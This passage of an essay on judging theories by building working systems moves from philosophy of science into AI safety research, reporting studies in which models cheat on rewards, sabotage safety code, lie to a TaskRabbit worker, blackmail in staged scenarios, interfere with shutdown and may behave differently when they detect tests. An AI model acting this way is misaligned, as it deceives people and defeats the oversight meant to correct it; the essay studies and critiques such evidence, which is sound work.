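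Selection across different people is worse, because it can happen without anyone doing anything wrong. If twenty teams independently test the same false theory, on average one will succeed by luck and write a paper, while the others move on. Someone who reads only the paper multiplies the odds that the theory is true by 10. Someone who knew all twenty results would also multiply those odds by 0.53, the ratio for a failure, nineteen times, and would estimate the theory's chance of being true at about one in a million.

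A survey of child-rearing that Kish described in 1959 had this fault within a single study. The researchers compared many experiences of infancy, such as nursing and toilet training, with later traits such as nail biting, and found some high correlations. *Prediction versus Accommodation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) explains that they compared so many pairs that some were likely to correlate by chance. Researchers who test 200 unrelated pairs, and accept any correlation that chance would produce one time in twenty, should expect to find about ten.

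The philosopher Deborah Mayo uses this case to explain what she calls a severe test, one that a claim would probably fail if it were false. The correlations in the survey had not passed such a test, because the researchers chose them after seeing which ones were high. Mayo would be unlikely to accept the figure of 17 per cent, because her tradition of statistics limits how often a method misleads its users and does not assign probabilities to theories. But a judge using either her standard or Bayes's rule has to ask how often a false claim would pass. Severity measures how much a pass should count, not how much a failure should. Building a ChatGPT alone is an extremely severe test, but failing it is almost no evidence against a theory.

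### Predicted results and fitted ones

Someone who already knows a result can adjust a theory until it fits. Philosophers have argued since at least the 1840s about how much the result then supports the theory.

In *Science as Successful Prediction* (1970), Imre Lakatos proposed judging a whole line of research by how it changes. In his account, researchers keep a hard core of central claims and surround it with secondary assumptions, which they revise when an experiment goes badly. The line is progressive if the revisions keep predicting unexpected facts and some of those predictions prove correct. If the revisions only explain results that are already known, the line has stopped making progress, however well it fits the data.

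John Worrall worked out why fitting earns so little. A theory usually leaves some quantities open, and researchers use data to fill them in. The wave theory of light, for example, doesn't specify the wavelength of the yellow light from a sodium lamp. A physicist can find it by shining the lamp through two narrow slits and measuring the bright bands on a screen:

wavelength = (spacing of the bands × distance between the slits) / distance to the screen

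With slits half a millimetre apart and a screen one metre away, the bands are about 1.18 millimetres apart, so the wavelength is about 0.00059 millimetres. The wave theory then fits the bands exactly, because the physicist used them to choose the wavelength. They support that wavelength only for someone who already has reason to believe in waves, which Worrall calls conditional confirmation. Then the physicist replaces the two slits with a single slit a tenth of a millimetre wide. The theory, with nothing left to adjust, implies that the first dark band will be 5.9 millimetres from the centre. If it is, the wave theory itself gains support.

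Engineers often fill in quantities of this kind. Solberg may try forty settings before her network learns to add, and her score on those practice sums then shows mainly that she found good settings, so the judge in her agreement keeps a second kind of arithmetic secret. Maximal update parametrization passed the equivalent of the single slit when engineers chose a learning rate on a small network and used the theory to set the rate for a large one.

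Colin Howson, who defends the use of Bayes's rule in science, explains the difference using ordinary probabilities. Suppose two theories start out equally likely, and the first implies that a network will need half the usual data. The second has an adjustable quantity with ten equally likely values, only one of which implies a halving. If the data requirement does halve, the first theory becomes ten times as likely as the second. The claimant can set the quantity to the value that fits, but that version started with only a tenth of the second theory's probability.

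Howson holds that it doesn't matter whether the claimant made the prediction before or after anyone knew the result. John Maynard Keynes thought the same, calling the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He argued that people who propose a theory before seeing the data usually have some other reason for it, and that this reason makes the theory stronger. Worrall also gives the date no weight in itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Prediction versus Accommodation*, Peter Achinstein traces the apparent advantage of prediction to other things, such as how researchers selected their evidence.

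A successful prediction sometimes deserves more trust than an account written after the results are known. In a thought experiment by Patrick Maher, one person watches 99 tosses of a coin, writes down the apparently random results, and predicts heads for the next toss. Another person writes down 100 results before the coin is tossed, also with heads as the last, and the first 99 turn out to be right. Nearly everyone would trust the second person's prediction more. The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is about one in 6 × 10²⁹, so the second person almost certainly has some way of knowing the results in advance. Marc Lange changed the example so that the 99 tosses alternate between tails and heads. Both people now predict that the pattern will continue, and there is little reason to trust one more than the other, because anyone can see the pattern.

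For the build test, this suggests that an advance prediction is most useful to outsiders. An expert who can see how a theory leads to a result hardly needs to know which came first. Iyer can't check Solberg's reasoning, so a dated post is his best protection against a theory that she has adjusted to fit the result. Historians disagree about whether scientists themselves give predictions extra credit. Stephen Brush concluded that they gave none to Einstein's prediction about starlight but did give it to Mendeleev's predictions of new chemical elements. Worrall and Eric Scerri dispute his conclusion about Mendeleev. *State of the field* finds similar disagreement about Fresnel's wave theory, which implied that a bright spot should appear in the middle of a round object's shadow.

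Fitting a claim to data can also be harmless. Mayo gives the example of a teacher who calculates a class's average test score. The teacher bases the claim entirely on the data, but it could hardly have fitted the data if it were false. Likewise, a programmer who reports that a network got 9,612 of 10,000 sums right doesn't need to have predicted that score. Fitting becomes a problem when the programmer offers the score as evidence for a theory of intelligence.

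### Deciding what a failure refutes

Two expeditions observed the solar eclipse of 1919, one in Brazil and one on the island of Príncipe. Each obtained measurements that supported Einstein, but a second set from Brazil seemed to contradict him. The astronomers discarded that set because they concluded that the Sun's heat had damaged a mirror. Mayo considers discarding it a proper use of evidence. Robert Hudson has argued that there were legitimate reasons to doubt the mirror explanation, and Mayo replies that the measurements were suspect enough to discard anyway.

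Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and philosopher, had argued some years earlier that nobody can test a theory by itself. The astronomers were testing Einstein's theory together with assumptions about the mirror, the photographs and the positions of the stars, and a wrong result showed only that at least one of these was false. Worrall's division of a theory into a core and more specific claims also comes from Duhem.

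The same difficulty explains why a true theory in the first case succeeds only about half the time. Suppose Solberg is right, but her network will pass only if the code has no serious bug, the network is large enough to show the effect, and the practice sums resemble the judge's. If each condition has an independent 80 per cent chance of holding, the chance that all three hold is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51. A failure might therefore mean that the theory is false or that at least one of these conditions was not met.

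A claimant can do something about Duhem's point, which people sometimes use as a general excuse. Before the main test, Solberg can run her code on a problem with a known answer, which would expose most serious bugs. She can also check the size of the network with a task known to need about that much capacity. If these checks raise her chance of passing with a true theory to 90 per cent, a failure cuts the estimate from 2 per cent to 0.2 per cent, as the second table shows.

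Whether you should blame a failure on the theory or on another assumption also depends on how confident you were in the theory beforehand. A failure with a ratio of 0.53 lowers an estimate of 99 per cent only to 98. Astronomers in the 1840s were at least that sure of Newton's theory of gravity, so when Uranus strayed from its calculated path, they blamed the assumption that they knew all the planets. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier calculated where another planet would have to be, and observers found Neptune in 1846 close to where Le Verrier had predicted. Le Verrier later explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit in the same way, with a planet he called Vulcan. Nobody ever found Vulcan, and the real explanation was that Newton's theory was slightly wrong.

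Both of Le Verrier's explanations were reasonable when he proposed them, because astronomers could look for the planets. A few defenders of phlogiston, a substance that burning things supposedly gave off, responded less reasonably when chemists showed that some materials gain weight as they burn. They claimed that phlogiston had negative weight. If Solberg blames a failure on the size of her network, her explanation is as reasonable as Le Verrier's were, provided she says what size would be enough, because the judge can then train a network of that size.

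In engineering, a single breakdown rarely refutes a theory, because something else may have caused it. Fellows (2009) describes how people allow for other causes before they blame the theory, but are likely to think it refuted if nobody can explain or fix the failure. Each repair that doesn't help rules out one more assumption that might have been at fault.

### Bunge's objection to practical success

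The philosopher Mario Bunge thought that a working device could never show that the theory behind it was true. The summary of *Technology as Applied Science* (Bunge, 1966) lists "the alleged validating power of action" among the problems that philosophers had neglected. His example, recounted in *Science, Technology, and the Science-Technology Relationship* (Radder, 2019), is the telescope. Telescope designers mostly use geometrical optics, in which light travels along straight lines. That theory is false, because light behaves as a wave, but the telescopes work. Making one also requires craft skills, such as grinding lenses, that nobody derives from a theory. Bunge concluded that the success of a technical rule can't justify a law, although a true law can justify a rule.

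Designers can rely on geometrical optics, although it is false, when its errors are smaller than those the user can tolerate. In geometrical optics, a perfect lens focuses a star's light to a point. In wave optics, the light forms a small disc whose angular radius is about 1.22 times the wavelength divided by the width of the lens. For green light and a lens ten centimetres wide, that radius is about 1.4 seconds of arc, far too small to matter to someone looking for the moons of Jupiter. A theory of the mind could also be false but accurate enough to help someone build a good chatbot.

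Radder replies that scientists rely on the same shortcuts when they test theories. Physicists can predict little about a particular laser from quantum mechanics until they add approximations, rules of thumb and numbers from other experiments. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright found at least six models in use for a single feature of laser light, each suited to a few kinds of experiment. Laboratory work also takes skill. If shortcuts and craft prevent a telescope from supporting a theory of light, they also prevent most experiments from supporting any theory, but Bunge wanted experiments to count as evidence.

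Bunge's example proves that a working device doesn't guarantee a true theory, but evidence rarely guarantees anything. How strongly a result supports a theory depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much likelier the result is if that theory is true than if its rival is. A clear view of Jupiter's moons through a telescope is about equally likely under wave optics and geometrical optics, so it hardly helps anyone choose between them. At high magnification, the same telescope also shows faint rings around a bright star. Wave optics predicts their size, while geometrical optics implies that there shouldn't be any. The designer of a build test should look for a result like this, which the rival theory makes unlikely.

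Bunge's example is also less damaging if a theory can be partly right. Psillos, who defends the view that successful science gets at the truth, calls a theory approximately true if it describes a world similar to ours in the most central or relevant features. By that standard, geometrical optics does well whenever the lens is much wider than the wavelength. Alai (2025), in *How should we judge current scientific theories?*, argues that some rejected theories must have had true components, because they made correct predictions that were too precise and unforeseeable to be luck.

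It can be hard to tell which components those were. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites cases in which claims that later proved entirely false seem to have produced impressive new predictions, including some in Ptolemy's astronomy, which had the Sun and planets circling the Earth. Gauvain Leconte concludes that a successful prediction entitles people to believe that some part of a theory is true, without knowing which part. Engineers can find out more easily than historians, because they can take a program apart and run it again.

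Partial truth is a particular problem with broad theories. If Solberg claims that coherence explains both learning and consciousness, her arithmetic test is evidence only about learning. Lange uses Nelson Goodman's term "arbitrary conjunction" for a set of claims in which evidence for one does not support the others. Solberg would have to show that her two claims are connected before a success with one could raise anyone's estimate of the other.

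### Research that shows nothing for years

People who work on an unfashionable idea often answer the build test by saying that it is too early to expect a working system. Diffusion models are a fair precedent for this answer, and neural networks in general are a better one. The mathematics of backpropagation, the standard way to work out how each parameter of a network should change, dates from 1970. In 2012 AlexNet, a network trained with backpropagation, won an image-recognition contest by such a wide margin that most of the field changed direction.

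Byrnes made this case in a debate about forecasts. Bouchard (2025) had argued in *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely* that even if someone discovered a better approach than today's language models, getting from the idea to artificial general intelligence would almost certainly take more than seven years. Byrnes, who also doubts that language models will get there, replied that the approach might already be ten years old. He wrote that many other approaches have been in development for years or decades, and "Nobody has heard of them because they're not doing impressive things yet." They might still have made a lot of progress.

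A theory may need more time to produce results, so a lack of them doesn't prove it has failed, but that is no reason to raise your estimate of it. Bad ideas also produce nothing impressive in their early years, and there are many more of them than good ones. If two of a thousand obscure approaches in development will eventually work, one picked at random has a 0.2 per cent chance of being good, and hearing that it needs more time doesn't improve that chance.

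The objection also weakens as the years pass. Suppose that in any year a sound line of research has a 5 per cent chance of its first impressive result, and an unsound one has a 0.5 per cent chance. If you start with a 2 per cent estimate that a theory is sound, and it produces nothing, your estimate falls slowly.

| Years without an impressive result | Estimate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% |
| 5 | 1.6% |
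| 10 | 1.3% |
| 20 | 0.8% |
| 40 | 0.3% |

Five years without a breakthrough should hardly worry anyone, but forty should, even though neural networks took about that long. Someone who gave up on them in 2005 would have been wrong, but might still have judged the evidence of the time correctly. Smaller results can slow the decline in your estimate. Each modest prediction that comes true would multiply the odds by a little more than 1, and a steady supply of them, which is what Lakatos looked for, could outweigh the missing breakthrough.

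Byrnes also argues against waiting because he guesses that once a new approach becomes impressive enough to alarm people, they will have between zero and two years to prepare for machines more capable than themselves. He points out that people take precautions against dangers they consider quite unlikely, and suggests that a 1 per cent chance can be enough. The same reasoning applies to a promising idea. If a project would return two hundred times its cost if the theory behind it is true, and nothing otherwise, a funder should pay for it whenever they estimate the theory's chance of being true at above half a per cent. By that rule, the theory in the table would still be worth funding after twenty years without a result, but not after forty.

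## Theories about danger and safety

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked on alignment at OpenAI, argued in 2023 that researchers would solve alignment through experiments, the same way they had gotten neural networks to work. He said almost all progress in deep learning had come from trying things, often with crude tricks. He doubted that mathematical proofs or abstract work on decision theory would help much, and compared interpretability research to trying to make a nuclear reactor safe by studying particle physics two hours before somebody switches it on. He wanted researchers to start from an idea about very capable systems and test it on the models they already had. He estimated that perhaps 300 people worked on alignment, compared with 100,000 in the rest of machine learning.

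One reader replied that alignment needed more proofs, but admitted there was a fair chance they had reasoned backwards from an existing belief. Making a system more capable requires finding only one way to improve it, while making it safe requires finding all the ways it could go wrong. Capability researchers can also break things and start again, which nobody can do once a system has caused a catastrophe. They succeed if their system scores high on the right tests, but no known score guarantees that a powerful system is aligned.

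The reply is slightly overstated. Engineers limit the traffic on a bridge and build in a safety margin rather than list every way it could collapse, and an AI developer can likewise make many failures harmless by restricting what the system is able to do. Experiments are also a quick way to find out that a safety method doesn't work, so Aschenbrenner had good reason to want more of them. But claims about capability and claims about safety do differ logically. One example is enough to prove that some network can play chess well, while no number of good answers can prove that a network will never help anyone make a weapon, and a single counterexample would refute it.

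Claims of danger have the same form as claims of capability. Anyone who says that a certain kind of training can turn a chatbot against its users needs to produce only one such chatbot. It is harder to show that a method prevents this, because one example is not enough.

A useful product is poor evidence about whether a theory of danger or safety is true. A chatbot that answers well 999 times in 1,000 may sell very well, but a theory of danger may be about the one bad answer. A company can also sell a popular chatbot trained with a safety method that does nothing, because few customers ask the questions where the method would matter. In both cases the product would sell about equally well whether the theory was true or false, so the likelihood ratio of its success is close to 1.

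### "PoC or GTFO"

Computer-security researchers have long tested claims of danger by asking for a working exploit. However convincing the argument for a flaw, nobody gets credit for it until someone has exploited it, preferably in a real product, or else in a small program written for the purpose. The slogan "PoC or GTFO" means, in cruder words, "show a proof of concept or leave."

In 2023 a LessWrong user called lc proposed applying this norm to AI alignment, mainly because of the incentives to exaggerate threats. In computer security, people soon forget a warning about an attack that never comes, but they remember who wrongly dismissed a warning, so the safest course is to list every conceivable attack. Large threats also make the people who study them more important and better paid. Beginners are often surprised by how many of their attacks almost work. These attacks usually fail over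 small technical details, because the defending engineers had anticipated them. Chess players call a similar mistake "seeing ghosts", when a player who can't work out a complicated position defends against threats that aren't there. lc considered alignment researchers sincere, but expected the same bias to make their predictions look better in retrospect than they were.

lc's main illustration is an imagined conversation about fingerd, a program that told people on other computers who was logged in to a machine. It set aside a fixed amount of memory for each request and did not check the length, so a longer request overwrote whatever was stored next to it. In the story, someone who once heard about such overflows at a party warns fingerd's programmer. Neither of them knows how the computer arranges a program in memory. They imagine an attack that would normally be impossible and settle on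 a defence against it, such as locking the memory that holds the program's instructions. Years later, most of the internet goes down. This part is based on a real event of 1988, when a self-copying program by Robert Morris, a graduate student, spread partly through fingerd. His attack left the existing instructions alone. It put new ones in the overlong request and diverted the computer to them.

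In lc's second version, the guest spends about eight weeks building a working attack before saying anything. The two can then test each proposed defence against it. Morris still brings down the internet, with a more advanced attack, but the two have at least reasoned from correct knowledge of how memory works. lc wanted alignment researchers to do the same by building a small model with the suspected flaw before suggesting fixes. lc's example was a mesa-optimizer, a model that has learned in training to pursue its own objective, which may differ from the one its developers trained it on.

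Commenters found several weaknesses in this. One pointed out that the first conversation takes five minutes and the second takes eight weeks, so one would expect the second to go better. Another replied that people spend most of the eight weeks discovering that they hadn't understood the problem. Also, even if nobody has demonstrated a hole, one may exist. Suppose five of twenty suspected threats are real, and researchers have demonstrated two of those five. Someone who prepares for all twenty wastes effort on fifteen, while someone who waits for demonstrations is unprepared for three. Which mistake is worse depends on how much effort the preparations take and how much damage the three threats would do.

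By 2023 researchers had examples of models that learned the wrong goal. In one well-known case, a game-playing program that had always found a coin at the right end of the level learned to run to the right, and ignored the coin when somebody moved it. A commenter who had worked on such examples called them weak proofs of concept for the danger people feared most, a model that behaves well in training because it plans to behave badly later. The programs did no such planning, more varied training data would have fixed the problem, and in most cases the researchers had produced the failure on purpose. The commenter wanted demonstrations that avoided at least one of these limitations.

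Another commenter preferred a gentler rule, that people with an argument but no demonstration should admit they are unsure. This suits most decisions about precautions, since people reasonably take them before any harm occurs, as when they insure a house. lc's stricter rule makes more sense for someone proposing a fix, because a fix for a failure nobody understands may address the wrong problem, for example by protecting the wrong part of a computer's memory.

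### Demonstrations since 2025

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported an effect they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, by training it further on programming requests answered with insecure code and no warning, then asked it about other things, including how to make a quick buck. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues recall that the model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. In the original study, it gave such answers about 20 per cent of the time on the eight main questions, while the unmodified model gave none.

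*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises the experiment's two controls. Training on secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did training on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching purposes. The second control is more informative because it kept the faulty code and changed only the reason for writing it. The result suggests that the model had learned something broader than a bad programming habit, perhaps the character of an assistant who harms people.

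Other researchers have reproduced the effect with different training data. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three models, one trained on medical material, one on financial and one on sports, using 168 questions on other subjects and eight answers to each. Their misalignment rates were 26.8, 34.5 and 27.3 per cent respectively. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning the openly available Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its misalignment rate from zero to 40.7 per cent.

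A model organism is an AI model that researchers have deliberately trained to show a suspected failure. The term comes from biology, where researchers breed fruit flies and mice to study a disease. The training data need not contain the failure. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes a model organism trained on conversations in which the user gives a correct answer and the model confirms it. The experimenters then check whether the model also confirms wrong answers. If it does, it has learned to agree with people, although the same data could equally have taught it to recognise the truth.

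In November 2025 Anthropic reported a case closer to ordinary practice. It concerned reward hacking, which means earning a high score in training without doing the task the score was supposed to measure. The researchers first gave a model documents about ways of cheating on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks from the company's own training programme that they knew allowed cheating. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also behaved worse on tests of other behaviour. When they asked it to work on code for safety research, it attempted sabotage in 12 per cent of cases. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites this result and a later one in which the rewards involved no harmful content.

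One of the remedies is also evidence about the cause. If the training tasks come with a statement that cheating is allowed, the model still learns to cheat but mostly doesn't become worse in other ways. The theory that the model is learning what kind of assistant it is would predict this, since an assistant that does something permitted is not a bad one. The theory that cheating itself spreads, as a habit of pursuing whatever the scoring system rewards, would not obviously predict it. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) gives an account of the second kind. Both theories may be partly right, but this kind of experiment can distinguish between them.

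These laboratory results remove part of one of the three limitations that the commenter listed in 2023. The experimenters chose the narrow fault, but nobody trained the models to praise Nazis or sabotage research. The fine-tuned chatbots show little sign of a long-term plan, and the results don't show that a model can behave well throughout training in order to stop afterwards.

### Staged and over-read demonstrations

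Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, think researchers have been too quick to conclude that AI systems are "scheming", or covertly and strategically pursuing their own goals. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), they compared studies of scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

The ape research seemed successful at first. Washoe, a chimpanzee, learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers. The recordings showed that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. They also left open the less impressive possibility that Nim made signs more or less at random until food arrived. In its most famous utterance, Nim used sixteen signs to ask repeatedly for an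 orange. Funding for the research collapsed after Terrace published his findings.

Summerfield and colleagues argue that many of the scheming studies rely on anecdotes, many lack a hypothesis and a control group, and few define in advance what would count as scheming. They also object that researchers often describe the results in language that assumes beliefs and intentions. The best-known anecdote comes from OpenAI's report on GPT-4, in which the model reportedly hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and lied to him by claiming to be blind. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and operated the website for the model. In a study of cheating at chess, one model tried to rewrite the position in 74 per cent of its games, which Summerfield and colleagues accept as cheating. But the study's definition also covered unexpected moves, which may simply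 be bad moves.

Summerfield and colleagues criticise the staging of experiments in which a model must choose between its task and decent behaviour. In one, a model playing a company's assistant could protect its goal by blackmailing an employee about an affair, and the story had ruled out other ways of reaching the goal. To show how much depends on the setting, they imagine telling a model to recommend one dessert while informing it that another is better. Nobody would call it a threat to humanity if the model wavered between the two, though many alarming experiments have the same structure.

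Security researchers could answer that every proof of concept is staged. Someone who breaks into a test machine chooses the machine and the moment, but the break-in still proves that the vulnerability exists. The researchers behind one of the criticised studies, in which a model concealed insider trading, defended it the same way by calling their result an existence proof. This defence works well for claims about what a model can do, but less well for claims about what models tend to do. An attacker will deliberately recreate the conditions in which a system fails, whereas the conditions in the blackmail story would have to arise by themselves, so it matters how often they do.

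Emergent misalignment is less open to the four criticisms than most of the studies they were aimed at, because Betley and colleagues had control groups and counted their results. But its measurement also has problems. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper from ETH Zurich, gave the same answers to different automatic judges with different scoring rules, and the share counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7 to 12.9 per cent. They also fine-tuned a small Llama model on harmless but peculiar material. Of its coherent answers, 5.88 per cent counted as misaligned after training on unpopular tastes in art and design, and 4.52 per cent after training on toilet humour.

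These figures are the equivalent of Terrace's recordings. An experimenter who finds a 6 per cent rate after training a model on insecure code has shown nothing specific to insecure code, because almost any odd training might have produced the same rate. Rates of 27 to 41 per cent are well above that background, but they came from other models and other judges, so one can't subtract 5 points and treat the rest as the true effect. For a clean comparison, one would train the same model separately on harmful data and on data that is merely peculiar, and use the same judge for both.

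Gupta and colleagues separate three things that a demonstration may establish: what a model does, what harm results, and why the model does it. Theories of danger are usually about the third. One of them holds that any system pursuing a goal has a reason to resist being switched off, because it can't reach the goal once it is off. In an experiment that seemed to confirm this, models told to solve a series of maths problems sometimes interfered with an instruction to shut down. A later investigation traced much of the behaviour to ambiguous instructions and the incentive to finish the task. The behaviour was real, and a company would want to know about it, but it was weak evidence for the theory until someone had removed the ambiguity and tried again. (Whether broader theories of doom can be tested at all is a separate dispute.)

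Gupta and colleagues also discuss the objection that waiting for strong evidence can itself be dangerous, as when opponents of regulation called for more evidence about tobacco and fossil fuels long after the harm was apparent. They answer that a plain observation of bad behaviour is enough to justify monitoring, outside evaluation and further study, provided nobody describes it as more than that. They similarly accept that exploratory work needs freedom to find out what is worth testing. The same approach seems right for the build test. A simple demonstration can justify properly investigating a theory of danger, but only the investigation can justify believing it.

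### How many tests a safety claim needs

Suppose the claimant has a method that makes a chatbot safe, and has tried the chatbot many times without a failure. If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a rate of *p* with 95 per cent confidence, the tester needs enough trials to bring that chance down to 5 per cent:

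(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ≈ 3 / p

Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, all without a failure |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million |

Showing that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. At a minute each, a person would need 500 hours to check the answers. A single failure raises the requirement to about 47,000 trials. A rate of 1 in 10,000 is not especially low for a popular chatbot, since a million conversations a day would produce a hundred failures.

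The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use, and it can mislead when they don't. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the usual test questions. But when they changed a question slightly, so that the user was bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7 per cent of the answers were misaligned. When the user asked about making a quick buck in the maritime industry, 4.3 per cent were. Someone who had asked only the usual questions, even 30,000 times, might have missed these failures and certified the model as safe.

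Attempts to repair a model can leave the same kind of gap. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when the code made up 90 per cent of the data, the model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4 per cent of the standard questions. The rate was 25 per cent when they asked for the answers as Python code. Further training on 10,000 examples of good conversation did not remove the problem. The original tests had found no misalignment in Betley's second control, which used insecure code written for teaching. Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1, a newer model trained on the same data, did show misalignment when the questions mentioned education.

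Testing a model assumes that it will behave the same way in real use, which may be false if it can tell the two apart. Such a model might misbehave 1 per cent of the time when it doesn't detect a test, and never when it does. If it detects 99 per cent of tests and never mistakes real use for a test, testers will see about one failure in 10,000 trials, while the public will see one in 100 uses. If it detects every test, testers will see no failures, however many trials they run.

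The possibility is realistic. Summerfield and colleagues cite a study in which models could very accurately distinguish transcripts of evaluations from transcripts of ordinary conversations. They object to the study's conclusion that the models "know" when somebody is testing them, because sorting other people's transcripts is a different skill. However, what the model knows doesn't matter for the statistics. Nobody thinks the fish-recipe model was hiding anything, but the tests were misleading because its behaviour depended on a cue they lacked. Testers can reduce the problem by drawing their questions from real conversations, though they will have few of these before the system is released.

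### Navaie's two asymmetries

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) distinguishes two ways in which proving safety differs from proving a capability. First, most AI research demonstrates the presence of something, such as higher accuracy, while safety research has to demonstrate the absence of dangerous behaviour. Second, most AI research improves the average case, while safety research has to limit the worst one. When a few failures cause most of the harm, average performance is a poor guide to how much harm a system does.

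A study can do well on one count and badly on the other. A team might look for the worst case by having experts attack the model, but then report only the attacks that failed. Another might report every dangerous answer it found, but average them into a single score in which a recipe for a poison counts the same as a rude remark.

In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie also looked at how safety researchers check their claims. Four of the papers were about training on human preferences, three about attacks on models or other safety tests, two about interpretability and one about robustness. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external team's attempt to break its central claim. Four reported results for the worst case or for hostile users. Nine discussed their limitations properly, the highest count on any of the five measures.

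With only ten papers, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share with independent verification runs from zero to 27.8 per cent. Navaie did the coding alone, and a fuller study of at least thirty papers, with a second coder, is under way. The measure also works poorly for new papers, which can hardly cite replications of themselves because other people need to read them first. The first paper on emergent misalignment would presumably have scored zero, though several groups have since reproduced the effect. A more informative study would take papers that are two years old and search for later attempts to repeat or break them.

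Navaie accepts that no finite set of tests can establish that a general-purpose system is safe, because nobody can list everything that users might ask it. He proposes a code of conduct for research, including levels of disclosure for sensitive findings, to make claims easier to check. He compares this to clinical trials, which can't cover every patient either but have made claims about medicines more reliable.

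### What a safety case adds

The same calculation applies to airliners, but the targets are stricter. Navaie cites a standard that catastrophic failures should happen less than once in a billion flight hours. To show this by the rule of three, a manufacturer would have to fly for three billion hours without a catastrophe, which would take one aircraft about 340,000 years. Manufacturers instead test parts and argue from the design. For instance, they might show that the aircraft can land with one engine, that each engine seldom fails, and that one engine's failure doesn't cause the other to fail.

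A safety case puts such reasoning in writing, as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), also from the UK AI Security Institute, outlines one for an imagined AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection. Staff send it a question, it works for perhaps twelve hours and returns something like a research paper, and then they reset the data centre.

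The agent is trained through debate. Two AI systems argue about whether an answer is right, a human judges, and the winner gets the reward. The hope is that a lie is harder to defend than the truth when an equally clever opponent is looking for flaws. In the version Buhl and colleagues describe, one system breaks its answer into smaller claims and the other estimates how probable each one is. The safety argument has four main steps.

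1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game about as well as it can be played.
2. An agent that plays this well gives correct answers, apart from a small fraction of errors.
3. The fraction stays small during use, because the debates and the training continue.
4. The agent can't do unacceptable damage with so few errors.

The fourth step makes the argument easier than a proof of perfect behaviour. Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions before each reset and one in 1,000 is wrong. That makes about ten wrong actions, and the sketch assumes the agent chose them to do as much harm as possible together. If serious damage would take at least a hundred wrong actions, the company has a comfortable margin. The argument fails if a single wrong action could cause serious damage, as it might for an agent that controls a power station, so Buhl and colleagues restrict the sketch to low-stakes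 uses.

They don't claim that anyone could yet complete the argument. The first step requires evidence that the agent isn't holding back in training by avoiding strategies that would have earned it more reward, and they don't know how to get such evidence reliably. The second step requires human judges without serious systematic biases. That step also fails if a debater can win with an argument that contains a mistake too hard for either side to find, a problem they hoped a new form of debate would solve. Earlier experiments had found that debate helps judges when the debaters have information the judge lacks, but had not found the same benefit when everyone has much the same information.

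Readers can test the claim "debate makes AI honest" only by testing honesty in general. The four steps break it into smaller claims, some of which need a proof and others an experiment, and a critic can attack any of them. A theory that supports only one step can still be valuable, and its author doesn't have to build a safe superintelligence to show its value.

Buhl and colleagues suggest that several independent arguments could together make a decent case even if each has flaws. If three arguments each have a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, and those chances are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is one in a thousand. But if all three rely on unbiased human judges, and there is a 5 per cent chance that the judges are biased in a way that makes all three wrong, the chance that they all fail is at least 5 per cent. Adding a fourth argument with the same reliance on the judges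 would not lower that minimum.

Model organisms offer one practical test of a safety method. A judge plants failures in some models, leaves others alone, and asks the claimant to say which are which. A method that catches all twenty planted failures could still miss up to 14 per cent of failures like them, by the same calculation as before, and failures that arise naturally may look different. *How to train your model organism* (2026) cites evidence that findings about the inner workings of such models depend strongly and unpredictably on how they were trained. The judge should therefore have several people plant the failures by different methods, without telling the claimant which methods they used.

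## When a system cannot or should not be built

A claimant without a working system may have a good reason. Building it might do harm, it might cost more than the claimant will ever be able to afford, or the theory might be about machines that nobody has made yet. People with empty theories give the same reasons, because these reasons tend to stop further questions. A reader can often tell the difference by asking what evidence the claimant could still produce if the reason were true. Someone who can't safely build or afford the whole system can usually produce some smaller piece of evidence.

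### When a demonstration could do harm

Nate Soares, an alignment researcher, argues in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* that people who learn how to align AI will probably learn how to make it more powerful first. He expects that anyone who could see how a language model computes its answers would find a mess of coincidences and makeshift fixes. Researchers would have to untangle this mess to direct the model toward a chosen goal. The mess also makes the model inefficient and prone to error, so untangling it would make the model faster and more accurate. Soares guesses that these gains in capability would come sooner, because flaws that hurt a model's performance are easier to spot than flaws that misdirect it. If he is right, a convincing demonstration of an alignment theory could help other people build the dangerous systems its author fears.

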